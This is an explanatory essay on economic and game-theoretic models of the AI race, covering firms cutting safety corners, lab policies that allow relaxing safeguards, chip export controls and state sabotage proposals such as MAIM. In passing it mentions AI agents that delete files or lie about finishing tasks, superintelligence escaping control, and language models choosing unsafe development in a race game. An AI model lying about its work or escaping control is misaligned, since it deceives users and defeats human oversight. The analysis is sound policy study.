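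This may explain why some heads of AI companies ask for regulation while spending billions on the race. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that such requests may not be purely public-spirited, because a rule that binds every firm relieves them all of the pressure to cut safety.

Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. With few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. Above the critical number of firms, it makes AGI more dangerous.

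*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three economists, reaches a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. Having at least two competitors creates the danger, but adding more makes them less reckless. It therefore seems fairly safe to conclude that a developer with a rival will take more risks than one without, but whether five labs are more dangerous than three depends much more on the details.

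### A disaster that cancels out

It seems obvious that a large enough disaster would make everyone stop. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. Two players can each deploy an AGI, at a cost of I. The AGI is safe with probability π and is then worth V. If it is unsafe, both players lose D. The player that doesn't deploy first gets a share, S, of the value if all goes well. Their expected payoffs are:

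- first to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- the other player: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever V is greater than I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

But deploying has a positive expected value only if V is more than (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ ((1 − S)π), a threshold that rises with D. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because players in it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

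Suppose the winner takes everything, the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and deploying it costs $10 billion. Each player will try to go first if the AGI is worth more than $12.5 billion. If a disaster would cost each player $1 trillion, deployment is worthwhile on average only if the AGI is worth more than about $263 billion. If a disaster would cost each player $10 trillion, that threshold is about $2.5 trillion, but the players still deploy above $12.5 billion. A worse disaster widens the range of AGI values at which they deploy at an expected loss.

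Players who think they are more careful than their rivals have even more reason to hurry. In the example with a $1 trillion disaster, suppose a player believes its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 79% chance. By going first, it expects to prevent $10 billion of harm to itself. That covers the cost of deployment, so it would deploy even an AGI that earned nothing. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI, who can't all be right about being the safest.

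### What if holding back prevents the disaster?

Tan's result depends on the assumption that if one player holds back, the other will certainly deploy an AGI that is just as dangerous, so waiting protects nobody. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which both sides survive if neither attacks. There, the prospect of a more destructive war does make each side more reluctant to strike first.

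Most real situations probably lie between these two cases. Let g be the chance that the rival deploys if a player holds back, and suppose there is no disaster if neither deploys. In a winner-take-all race, deploying is then better only if V is more than

(I + (1 − g)(1 − π)D) ÷ π.

With the same cost and safety as before, the AGI must be worth at least this much before a player deploys:

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Disaster costs $1 trillion | Disaster costs $10 trillion |
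|---|---|---|
| 100% | $12.5 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 90% | $37.5 billion | $263 billion |
| 50% | $138 billion | $1.3 trillion |
| 0% | $263 billion | $2.5 trillion |

The size of the disaster affects the choice between racing and restraint unless the rival is certain to go ahead. Even a 10% chance that restraint will prevent the disaster is enough to make its size matter.

Each player's decision now depends on what it expects the other to do. If the AGI is worth $100 billion and the disaster costs $1 trillion, a player should deploy if it thinks its rival is more than 65% likely to do so, and otherwise hold back. Both players can therefore wait if they trust each other, but they will both rush if they don't. Trust can matter as much as the danger, as it does in the models of restraint by Fudenberg and Koh.

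Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their players are deciding whether to start racing, whereas in a race already under way each side assumes the other will advance. Some labs may think this way, but such beliefs can change. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. If so, a player that hurries because it expects its rival to deploy may make that deployment more likely.

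Restraint is harder with more rivals, because a lab that holds back can prevent the disaster only if all the others do too. If a lab has one rival that is 80% likely to hold back, its own restraint has an 80% chance of preventing the disaster. With four such rivals deciding independently, the chance is 41%.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms can also be too slow. In its model, a firm pays for part of the damage its product causes, can withdraw a product that proves unsafe, and can learn from a rival's experience. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the firms stop rushing and start waiting, each hoping the other will try it first. When the risk is high enough, neither goes first. The model fits a faulty product that a company can recall well. A superintelligence that escapes control would be closer to Tan's case, because nobody could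 withdraw it and there might be no rival left to learn from it.

### Rushed work in structural biology

These models assume that people cut corners when they compete. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) tested this assumption on structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Researchers deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, which scores each structure on objective measures of quality, such as how fine a detail the experiment could detect.

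Hill and Stein used what was known about each protein at the start of a project to predict how often other scientists would cite the work, and treated that prediction as a measure of the project's promise. Projects at the 90th percentile of promise were four percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be in a race with another team than projects at the 10th. Researchers also finished them more than two months sooner, and the quality of the work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

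Difficulty does not seem to fully explain the lower quality of work on important proteins, because adjusting for complexity barely changed the results. Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to map a wide variety of structures. These groups cared less about being first, and only about 20% of their structures ever appeared in journals, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. The quality of their work fell less on promising proteins than other groups' did, although difficulty should have affected both equally. In a separate survey experiment, scientists from several fields worked faster and planned fewer quality checks when the researchers led them to think a project was very competitive.

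The prize in these races is fairly modest. Hill and Stein (2023) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that a team that lost a race was only 2.6% less likely to publish its work. Scientists rushed even though the loser kept most of the reward.

Other researchers later repeated many of the rushed experiments and recovered most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that these repairs have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, at $120,000 per structure. These findings are good evidence that competition makes skilled people less careful. But a poor-quality protein structure endangers nobody, so the findings can't show whether the same people would also hurry if the shortcut might kill them.

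### A race game with people and language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play a simplified AI race and compared them with people who had played it in an earlier study by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han. In each round, two players choose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moves a player forward one step and immediately earns 0.6 or 1 point, while an unsafe choice moves a player one and a half steps and immediately earns 2 or 2.4 points. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever is ahead at the end gets 100 points, or the players split them if they tie.

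The winner may then lose everything. The chance of this equals the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The loser keeps its points.

In a nine-round race, two players who always choose safety get 59 points each. If one makes a single unsafe choice, that player finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. With a maximum risk of 60%, the player's chance of losing everything is about 7%, and the expected score is 103 points. The rival gets fewer than nine. Taking a little risk is therefore very tempting, although two players who always choose the unsafe option expect only about 27 points each.

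People chose unsafe development 56% of the time in the first five rounds. They chose it more often when they were behind and after their rival had chosen it. In Kassab and Xie's game, players who fell behind spent less, so those who are behind may put in less effort and still take more risks. Domingos and Han found no clear difference between races with a maximum risk of 60% and those with 90%, although their theoretical model, in which successful strategies spread by imitation, predicted that unsafe choices would fall from 98% to 2%.

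The language models differed greatly in how often they chose unsafe development. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and 54% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Pham and colleagues identified eleven patterns of play. Most models kept to a few of them, while the people as a group used all eleven.

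A low score is weak evidence that a model is cautious, because the model may not have understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time.

The game also leaves out the shared danger that makes real races troubling, since only the winner can suffer the setback. The human results show that people will risk their own winnings to get ahead. By Tan's argument, players would have even less reason for caution if the setback hit both, because a careful player who lost would no longer be safe.

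### What labs' policies say about competitors

Three leading labs have addressed this problem in their safety policies. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became too capable for its safety measures. The company envisaged loosening this commitment substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

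In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic went further and said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protection. It reasoned that it would then be adding little to the total risk. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause even if others did not, and separated its own plans from what it recommended for the whole industry. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

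OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, would announce the adjustment, and would still keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

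These clauses, which let a lab relax its safeguards, show that the labs expected to face the choice in Tan's model. They aren't evidence that any lab has relaxed its safeguards. In its 2024 argument, Anthropic assumed that the danger would exist whatever it did, which is the same as setting g close to 100%.

That argument is weaker if each system can cause its own catastrophe. Suppose one lab's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a second lab then releases an equally dangerous one. If the two risks are independent, the total rises to 19%, so the second lab adds almost as much danger as the first. The second lab adds little only if the two systems would fail in the same circumstances, or if the first is already very likely to cause a catastrophe.

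### When safety helps, and when delay hurts

Safety work doesn't always slow a lab down. Customers don't want an AI agent that deletes their files or lies about having finished a task, so a lab that fixes these faults may sell more. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) similarly argues that countries should put resilience and risk management at the core of a competitive AI strategy.

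Some research also improves safety and capability together. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on people's judgments of its behaviour, partly because they wanted AI to pursue the goals people intended. OpenAI later applied the method to language models, and in 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. ChatGPT, which used a similar method, came out that November and greatly intensified the race.

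In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the first part of s may leave a team's score unchanged or even raise it. Competition would then push every team up to that level of safety, and teams would cut corners only above it. How much this helps depends on which dangers remain. Labs have the least commercial reason to work on rare disasters, the kind these race models are about, because customers can't notice a one-in-a-hundred chance that next year's AI will escape control the way they notice a fault that appears every week.

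Delay can also do harm. Han, Pereira and colleagues, whose model the race game comes from, worked out in *To regulate or not* (2019) when competitors as a group do better by taking risks. Suppose the race is short, the prize is very large, and players who develop unsafely collect it 1.5 times as quickly but may lose everything. Speed is worth the risk for the group if the chance of losing everything is below 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%.

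When the risk is above 33%, everyone would do better by being safe, but safe players don't necessarily prevail. Two players of the same kind each get half the prize, while an unsafe player takes all of it from a safe one. If both kinds of rival are equally common, the unsafe player wins three times as much as the safe one, and its extra speed multiplies that by 1.5. Safety therefore spreads by itself only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, the competitors need some outside pressure to be safe. Han and colleagues warn that below 33%, such pressure could leave them worse off.

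The calculation includes only what happens to the competitors. A 30% chance of losing everything might be a fair bet for a startup's shareholders, but it would be terrible for bystanders if they could lose everything too.

A slower race can be more dangerous. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that if a system is risky simply because it is in use, going slowly means living with that risk for longer. Delay also postpones any benefits from AGI. At a discount rate of 5%, waiting a year reduces AGI's value to society by about 5%. If a disaster would destroy only that value, the wait is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of disaster by more than about five percentage points. If the disaster would also destroy existing things worth four times as much, one point is enough. A lab with a rival a month behind would lose far more by waiting a year, because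 the rival would probably win the prize.

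## How governments compete

A company that decides AGI isn't worth pursuing can close the project and go back to selling software, but a country that gives up still has to deal with whoever builds it. Governments want income from a new technology, as companies do, but they also want security and international standing, and they may fear a rival's success more than they value their own.

This makes a race much harder to leave. In the earlier example of two labs racing for a $100 billion prize, each lab spent $6.5 billion a year and the loser got nothing. Suppose instead that the competitors are two states, and that the winner gains $100 billion while the other loses $100 billion. With the same cost formula and discount rate, each state spends about $21 billion a year. The gain and loss cancel out, so the two together get nothing for this money, and each expects to end up $30 billion worse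 off than if neither had started. But a state that drops out expects to lose $70 billion, because its rival still succeeds alone, somewhat later. Both therefore stay in, whereas a firm that expected to lose $30 billion would quit.

States can also hinder each other in ways that would be crimes if a company did them. A government can forbid others to sell chips to its rival, and it can hack or bomb the rival's computers.

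### Paying for the work

A government can lower labs' costs by funding research, or raise the reward for success by promising to buy the result. In the race models, either policy makes labs work harder. Government orders matter most when nobody else wants the early versions. In 1962 the American government bought nearly all the integrated circuits made in the country, at about $50 each, mostly for missiles and the Apollo programme. Manufacturers learned to make the circuits cheaply by filling those orders. By 1968 the average price was $2.33, and most of the buyers were civilian.

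AI labs already have plenty of civilian customers, so government orders probably matter less to them. Quick permits to build data centres and power stations may be more useful to them, and the Trump administration has made faster permitting a large part of its AI policy.

### Japan's Fifth Generation computer

A government can also set up its own project. In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) invited foreign experts to Tokyo to hear its plans for a new kind of computer. The ten-year Fifth Generation project began in 1982. MITI wanted an "epoch-making computer" as fast as a supercomputer, on which others could build AI, according to Boston Global Forum's *Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* (2025). The machine would use many processors at once and run logic programs, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows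 from them.

Foreign governments reacted to Japan's Fifth Generation project years before it had produced a machine. Treleaven recalls in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that the government delegations at the Tokyo conference concluded that Japan had a fundamentally better way of organising industrial research, and that the project could make it the world leader in computers. Britain set up the Alvey programme and the European Community set up ESPRIT. In the United States, the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, started Strategic Computing, and a group of companies founded a joint laboratory called MCC.

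| Programme | Years | Budget | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–92 | About $400 million | Parallel computers for logic programs, and trained engineers |
| Strategic Computing (United States) | 1983–93 | About $1 billion | Advances in parallel computing, speech recognition and driverless vehicles |
| MCC (American companies) | From 1983 | Mostly fees from member companies | Software and chip design tools, and Cyc, a hand-written database of common sense |
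| Alvey (Britain) | 1983–88 | £350 million, including £200 million from the government | Closer ties between universities and companies |
| ESPRIT (European Community), first phase | 1984–88 | 1.5 billion ECU, half of it from the Community | Cross-border research, common standards and a parallel computer called Supernode |

The foreign responses to Japan's project together cost several times as much as the project itself, although DARPA wanted much of its programme anyway and found Japan a useful argument for it in Congress.

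MITI's computer attracted hardly any customers. Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* describes how the ministry unveiled a machine in 1988, hoped to have it on the market by 1991, and eventually gave the software away, to little interest. Ordinary processors had improved so quickly that few people wanted a special machine for an unfamiliar kind of programming. Engineers thought more highly of the work than buyers did. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that experts at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, thought the project was more or less on track, though it had moved away from AI. A *New York Times* article on the website of San José State University credits the project with training hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers.

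DARPA had planned a driverless army vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles. None became the intelligent machine that the programme's supporters had described. But in the late 1980s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used a van from the programme to train a small neural network to steer by imitating a human driver. The network was much closer to modern AI than the logic programs the governments were worried about.

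In Europe the main result was probably closer collaboration among companies and universities, which was a real benefit but had little to do with beating Japan. Treleaven writes that before the conference they had little contact even within one country. Afterwards joint research became the normal way to spend public money, and his own university, University College London, worked more closely with Philips, Siemens and Thomson than with any British firm.

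A rival's plan had led the governments to compete over an approach that turned out to be wrong. Today's labs already sell products, so a government that copies them is relying on more than a conference. But it could still spend ten years on a method that someone else makes obsolete.

### Keeping chips from a rival

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but not consistently. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials would judge each application separately instead of refusing it by default. BIS (2026) argued in a statement that controlled sales would strengthen American technology.

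Chinese labs could also use chips they couldn't import by renting them in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop this. In announcing it, BIS (2026) took the unusual step of noting that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US rule that requires suppliers of advanced American chips to get a licence if they know that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure based on a chip's speed and the precision of its arithmetic. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while Google DeepMind may have a million or more. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting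 up the work. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for many chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases but expects to need a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing. If each new Moonshot model is two months behind the best American one at release, the lag grows to eight months over a six-month wait for the next model, averaging five. Over a one-year wait, it grows to 14 months and averages eight. This calculation favors Moonshot because it assumes that the next model would be no further behind at release.

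The estimate is a forecast, made by unnamed people a week after the rule took effect. Part of the slowdown also comes from OpenAI and Anthropic getting better at preventing distillation, which is one reason Moonshot's rival Z.AI missed its November date for a model with about 3 trillion parameters. Shortages can also push a lab to find more efficient methods. In the meantime Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters, which it says performs as well as models about three or four times as large.

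The longer-term effect depends on China's own chip factories. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates how much more computing power the United States will have than Chinese firms under two American policies.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell China access through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
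| Enforce strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that tighter controls would only make China self-reliant sooner. If he is right, strict controls with fast Chinese growth would leave the same fivefold gap in 2030 as open access with slow Chinese growth. The controls would then have given the United States a much larger lead for a few years, but no added lead afterwards. That temporary lead would be worth speeding up China's self-reliance if AI takes over its own research in 2027, but not if AGI arrives in 2050.

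The Chinese government is pushing its companies to do without American chips. This slows Chinese labs now, but it is meant to give Chinese chipmakers customers to learn from.

### Taking over the labs

Governments have taken control of private technology before, mostly in wartime. In 1917 patent disputes were holding up aircraft production, so the American government pushed the manufacturers into sharing their patents. The Navy took over most of the country's private radio stations the same year. In 1946 Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission, which owned the country's fissile material and the factories that made it.

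In 2024 a US congressional advisory body on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to get AGI first, as Rendall and colleagues recount. Such a programme might pool the chips and researchers of several labs. It would end the pressure on those labs to cut corners to beat one another, but states would then be competing instead of companies.

Armstrong and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of the trade-off. If five labs have an enmity of 0.5, each knows only its own capability, and µ is 1, the chance of disaster is 72%. Merging them into two national projects with the same enmity lowers it to 56%. But if governments hate losing to each other so much that enmity rises to 1, the chance of disaster is 67%, and most of the benefit of merging is lost.

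### Threatening a rival's project

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed a way for states to deter one another from racing to build superintelligence. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that a country close to superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it keeps control of the AI or loses it, so the rivals have good reason to sabotage the project. They could start by spying and secretly spoiling training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. If every state expects its rivals to respond this way, none gains by racing to build superintelligence.

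Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that states could deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage rival projects. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They wanted states to state in advance which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres away from cities, and allow some inspection so that nobody attacked by mistake.

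Suppose the United States is 21 months from AGI and China is 24. If Chinese sabotage delays the United States by six months, China moves three months ahead. If the United States then does the same to China, it regains its lead, and both countries finish six months later than they would have without sabotage. Sabotage is most tempting in a close race, because a short delay can change the winner.

Deterrence might delay progress, but *Against racing to AGI* considers it implausible that it would stop progress permanently. The paper also warns that if labs learn to protect themselves against hacking and other sabotage, missiles will be the only threat left. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would attack a nuclear power over something that looks harmless, but they think either might take the risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. However, an outsider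 may not be able to see this.

Tan argues that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because the loser of an AGI race could not strike back once the winner dominated every field. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes the same argument. This is a strong objection to relying on retaliation after AGI, but MAIM relies on attacking before AGI arrives. It could still work if the last stage of development took a year, though a rival might find out too late if that stage took only two weeks.

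Attacks can also make the other side try harder. After Israel bombed a nuclear reactor near Baghdad in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret effort to make material for a bomb. A big AI data centre is harder to hide because it uses so much electricity, but a government could put one underground or spread the work across many sites.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes that the two countries restrain themselves, reassure each other and become more resilient rather than depend on threats. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues instead that developing AGI faster could make relations more stable, because it would bring clarity sooner. That might be true if the rivalry is based on false fears, but if the fears are justified, developing AGI faster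 would be a bad way to confirm them.

### A game of sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the contest as a series of games between the United States and China. The first is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Both economies would grow most if the countries cooperated, but whatever one country does, the other does better by sabotaging it, so in equilibrium both choose sabotage.

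Some made-up payoffs, which are not Root's, show why:

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 4 each | US 1, China 5 |
| United States sabotages | US 5, China 1 | 2 each |

Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of a preemptive strike, and finds that each makes the contest less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition often helps people cooperate. In the repeated game, each of two countries responds to any sabotage by sabotaging forever. With the payoffs above, they can cooperate if each values next year at least a third as much as this year. But if a wonder weapon raises the payoff for sabotaging alone from 5 to 20, each must value next year at least 89% as much as this year. A weapon that leaves the victim unable to respond would remove the threat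 of retaliation.

Cooperation becomes possible in Root's last version, which adds the accumulating risks of misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous technology. Suppose each country that chooses sabotage adds a danger that lowers each country's payoff by 1.5. A lone saboteur then gets 3.5, less than the 4 it would get by cooperating. If the other country is already sabotaging, a country gets −1 by joining in and −0.5 by holding back, so cooperation is now better in both cases. This result holds only because each country's restraint reduces the danger, which it doesn't in Tan's model.

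The starting point is open to dispute. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* separates the game of building nuclear weapons from the game of using them, which people who talk about an AI race often confuse. Root's choice of two governments as the main players also leaves little room for labs that compete with others in their own country and whose aims sometimes differ from their government's. A more basic question is whether Washington and Beijing are pursuing the same goal.

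### One race or two

The US government talks as if there were one race. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race* and said it wanted global dominance in AI. In September 2026 Trump wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But most of the plan is about deregulation, data centres, adoption and getting other countries to buy American technology, and it sets no target for AGI. The decision to allow H200 sales is also hard to reconcile with an all-out race, as Rendall and colleagues point out.

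The AI Plus programme, which China's cabinet set out in August 2025, is more openly about using AI. It covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. It calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but sets no target for AGI.

Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, compares the American effort to a sprint and the Chinese one to a marathon. He notes that Beijing has pressed employers to slow job losses and has built a formal system for regulating AI, which it offers to countries that adopt Chinese models. Rendall and colleagues write that neither side has yet imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and that China does not publicly appear to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They blame American companies and officials for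 much of the talk of a race.

A government's public silence about a race is weak evidence that it isn't racing. Soviet officials denied for years that they had been racing to the Moon. Chinese labs, meanwhile, have stated their goals publicly. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a starting point and superintelligence the final goal. Like American executives, both men have investors and recruits to impress, but their companies keep building larger general models that are only months behind the American ones.

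The leading labs in both countries seem to be in much the same race, while their governments want somewhat different things from it. Beijing's goals could change quickly if its leaders came to believe that superintelligence was close, and many of the chips, power stations and engineers it is assembling for AI Plus would also be useful for building superintelligence.

American chip controls can't separate the two goals either, because a company that automates factories and a lab that wants to automate research may rent the same machines. Even if the Chinese government cares mainly about the factories, it has reason to see the November rule as an attack on its economy and to build more chips of its own, some of which will go to the labs.

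## How the race is described, and what the description does

In a footrace, the runners follow the same track to the same finish, and they are similar enough that comparing their times is meaningful. One wins and the rest get little. People who call AI development a race rarely claim that it has all these features, but their advice often depends on them. Giving up safety for a few months' lead makes sense only if those months decide something important.

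### How well AI fits the picture

The American labs and their closest Chinese rivals are taking much the same approach, but some leading Chinese scientists doubt that it leads to AGI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award for computer science, think AGI would need a body that can act in the physical world. If they are right, the country with the best chatbots may not be the closest to AGI.

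In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that the race has no finish line. Military powers keep adding new capabilities, so the only way to win for good would be to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do research, or threaten it with annihilation. They admit that AI able to improve itself might give its owner a lasting lead, but they expect limits on hardware and electricity to slow the leader until others catch up. That may well be right, but it is a forecast about AI, which objections to the race metaphor can't settle.

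It is also unclear who is competing. Politicians describe a race between two countries, but the American side consists of five large labs trying to beat one another. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), writes that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win" and thinks the actual AGI race is mostly among American companies. Transformer's funding figures fit this view. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from investors and its public listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

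Unlike a runner in a race, an AI lab that speeds up may help its rivals speed up too. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Arbel and Tokson mention two exceptions, stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where leads have lasted for decades. Much of the knowledge behind both is in factories and hard to copy. The chip-printing machines matter for AI because a country could have a lasting lead in chips even if every lead in models disappeared within months.

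Those who fall behind in the AI race still do fairly well at the moment. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* finds that the most popular model among users of Cursor, a coding tool, changed nearly every month in 2025. Chinese models released around Lunar New Year 2026 were within a few percent of the best American ones, at about a tenth of the price. In *The Great AI Game*, Späth (2026) argues that most countries can get all the AI they need without building a leading model, but he thinks that for the United States and China the contest is "genuinely first-past-the-post".

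The word "race" is a poor description of today's market. It would fit much better if one lab came close to automating its own research and others could no longer copy it.

### Five ways to describe the contest

People who talk about an arms race treat AI mainly as a source of military power. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which had military contracts, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, later said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means making AI pursue the goals people intend. The same person can use more than one description. Two months after his advertisement, Wang co-wrote the MAIM proposal, which was meant to deter a race.

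In the second description, the contest is a sprint to AGI whose winner will dominate. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He wanted the United States to build quickly and keep its secrets from China. As Rendall and colleagues recount, he also thought a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment to work on safety.

David Sacks, as White House adviser on AI, preferred to describe the race as a contest over adoption, which America would win if "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". This leads to almost the opposite policy on chips. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to build its own. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate's Democrats, also wanted America to win but disagreed with Sacks about what winning meant. When Trump allowed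 Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, Schumer attacked the decision in *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Donald Trump’s Reckless Decision* because it would help China win the AI race.

One of Anthropic's company values is to ignite a "race to the top on safety." The idea is that if one lab is visibly careful, customers, employees and regulators will expect the same of its rivals. There is some evidence for this. OpenAI published a similar document three months after Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But governments were also asking for such policies, so imitation may be only part of the reason. The labs later also adopted similar clauses that allow them to relax their safeguards.

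Finally, some people warn of what Rendall and colleagues call "a race that all humanity could lose". Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the beliefs of people who want to race and conclude that racing is a mistake. They argue that the more valuable it is to be first, the more dangerous it is to try, because rivals have more reason to attack or cut corners.

| Description | How someone wins | Should America sell China advanced chips? | Should labs slow down for safety? |
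|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | By having stronger forces | No | No |
| Sprint to AGI | By arriving first | No | Only if the lead is large enough |
| Contest over adoption | By having the most users | Usually | When users want it |
| Race to the top on safety | By setting a standard that others copy | It doesn't settle this | Yes, while staying competitive |
| Race that everyone loses | Nobody does | Only if it makes restraint easier | Yes, together |

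### How talk can start a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) gave the first full account of what describing AI development as a race might do. They wrote it in late 2017, a few months after the Chinese government said it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. They considered the dangers of the description separately from the dangers of an actual race, such as cutting corners on safety or starting a war. They thought the description had some basis, since companies were competing for a small number of researchers and governments were announcing ambitious goals. But they wanted researchers to find descriptions that would encourage cooperation.

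Talk of a race could affect budgets first. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while companies that sell AI to the military warned about China. This is only a correlation. The Pentagon had other reasons to spend more, since AI improved a great deal in those years and the war in Ukraine showed what drones could do. A failed attempt to get government money is better evidence about motives. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that it was just a sales pitch.

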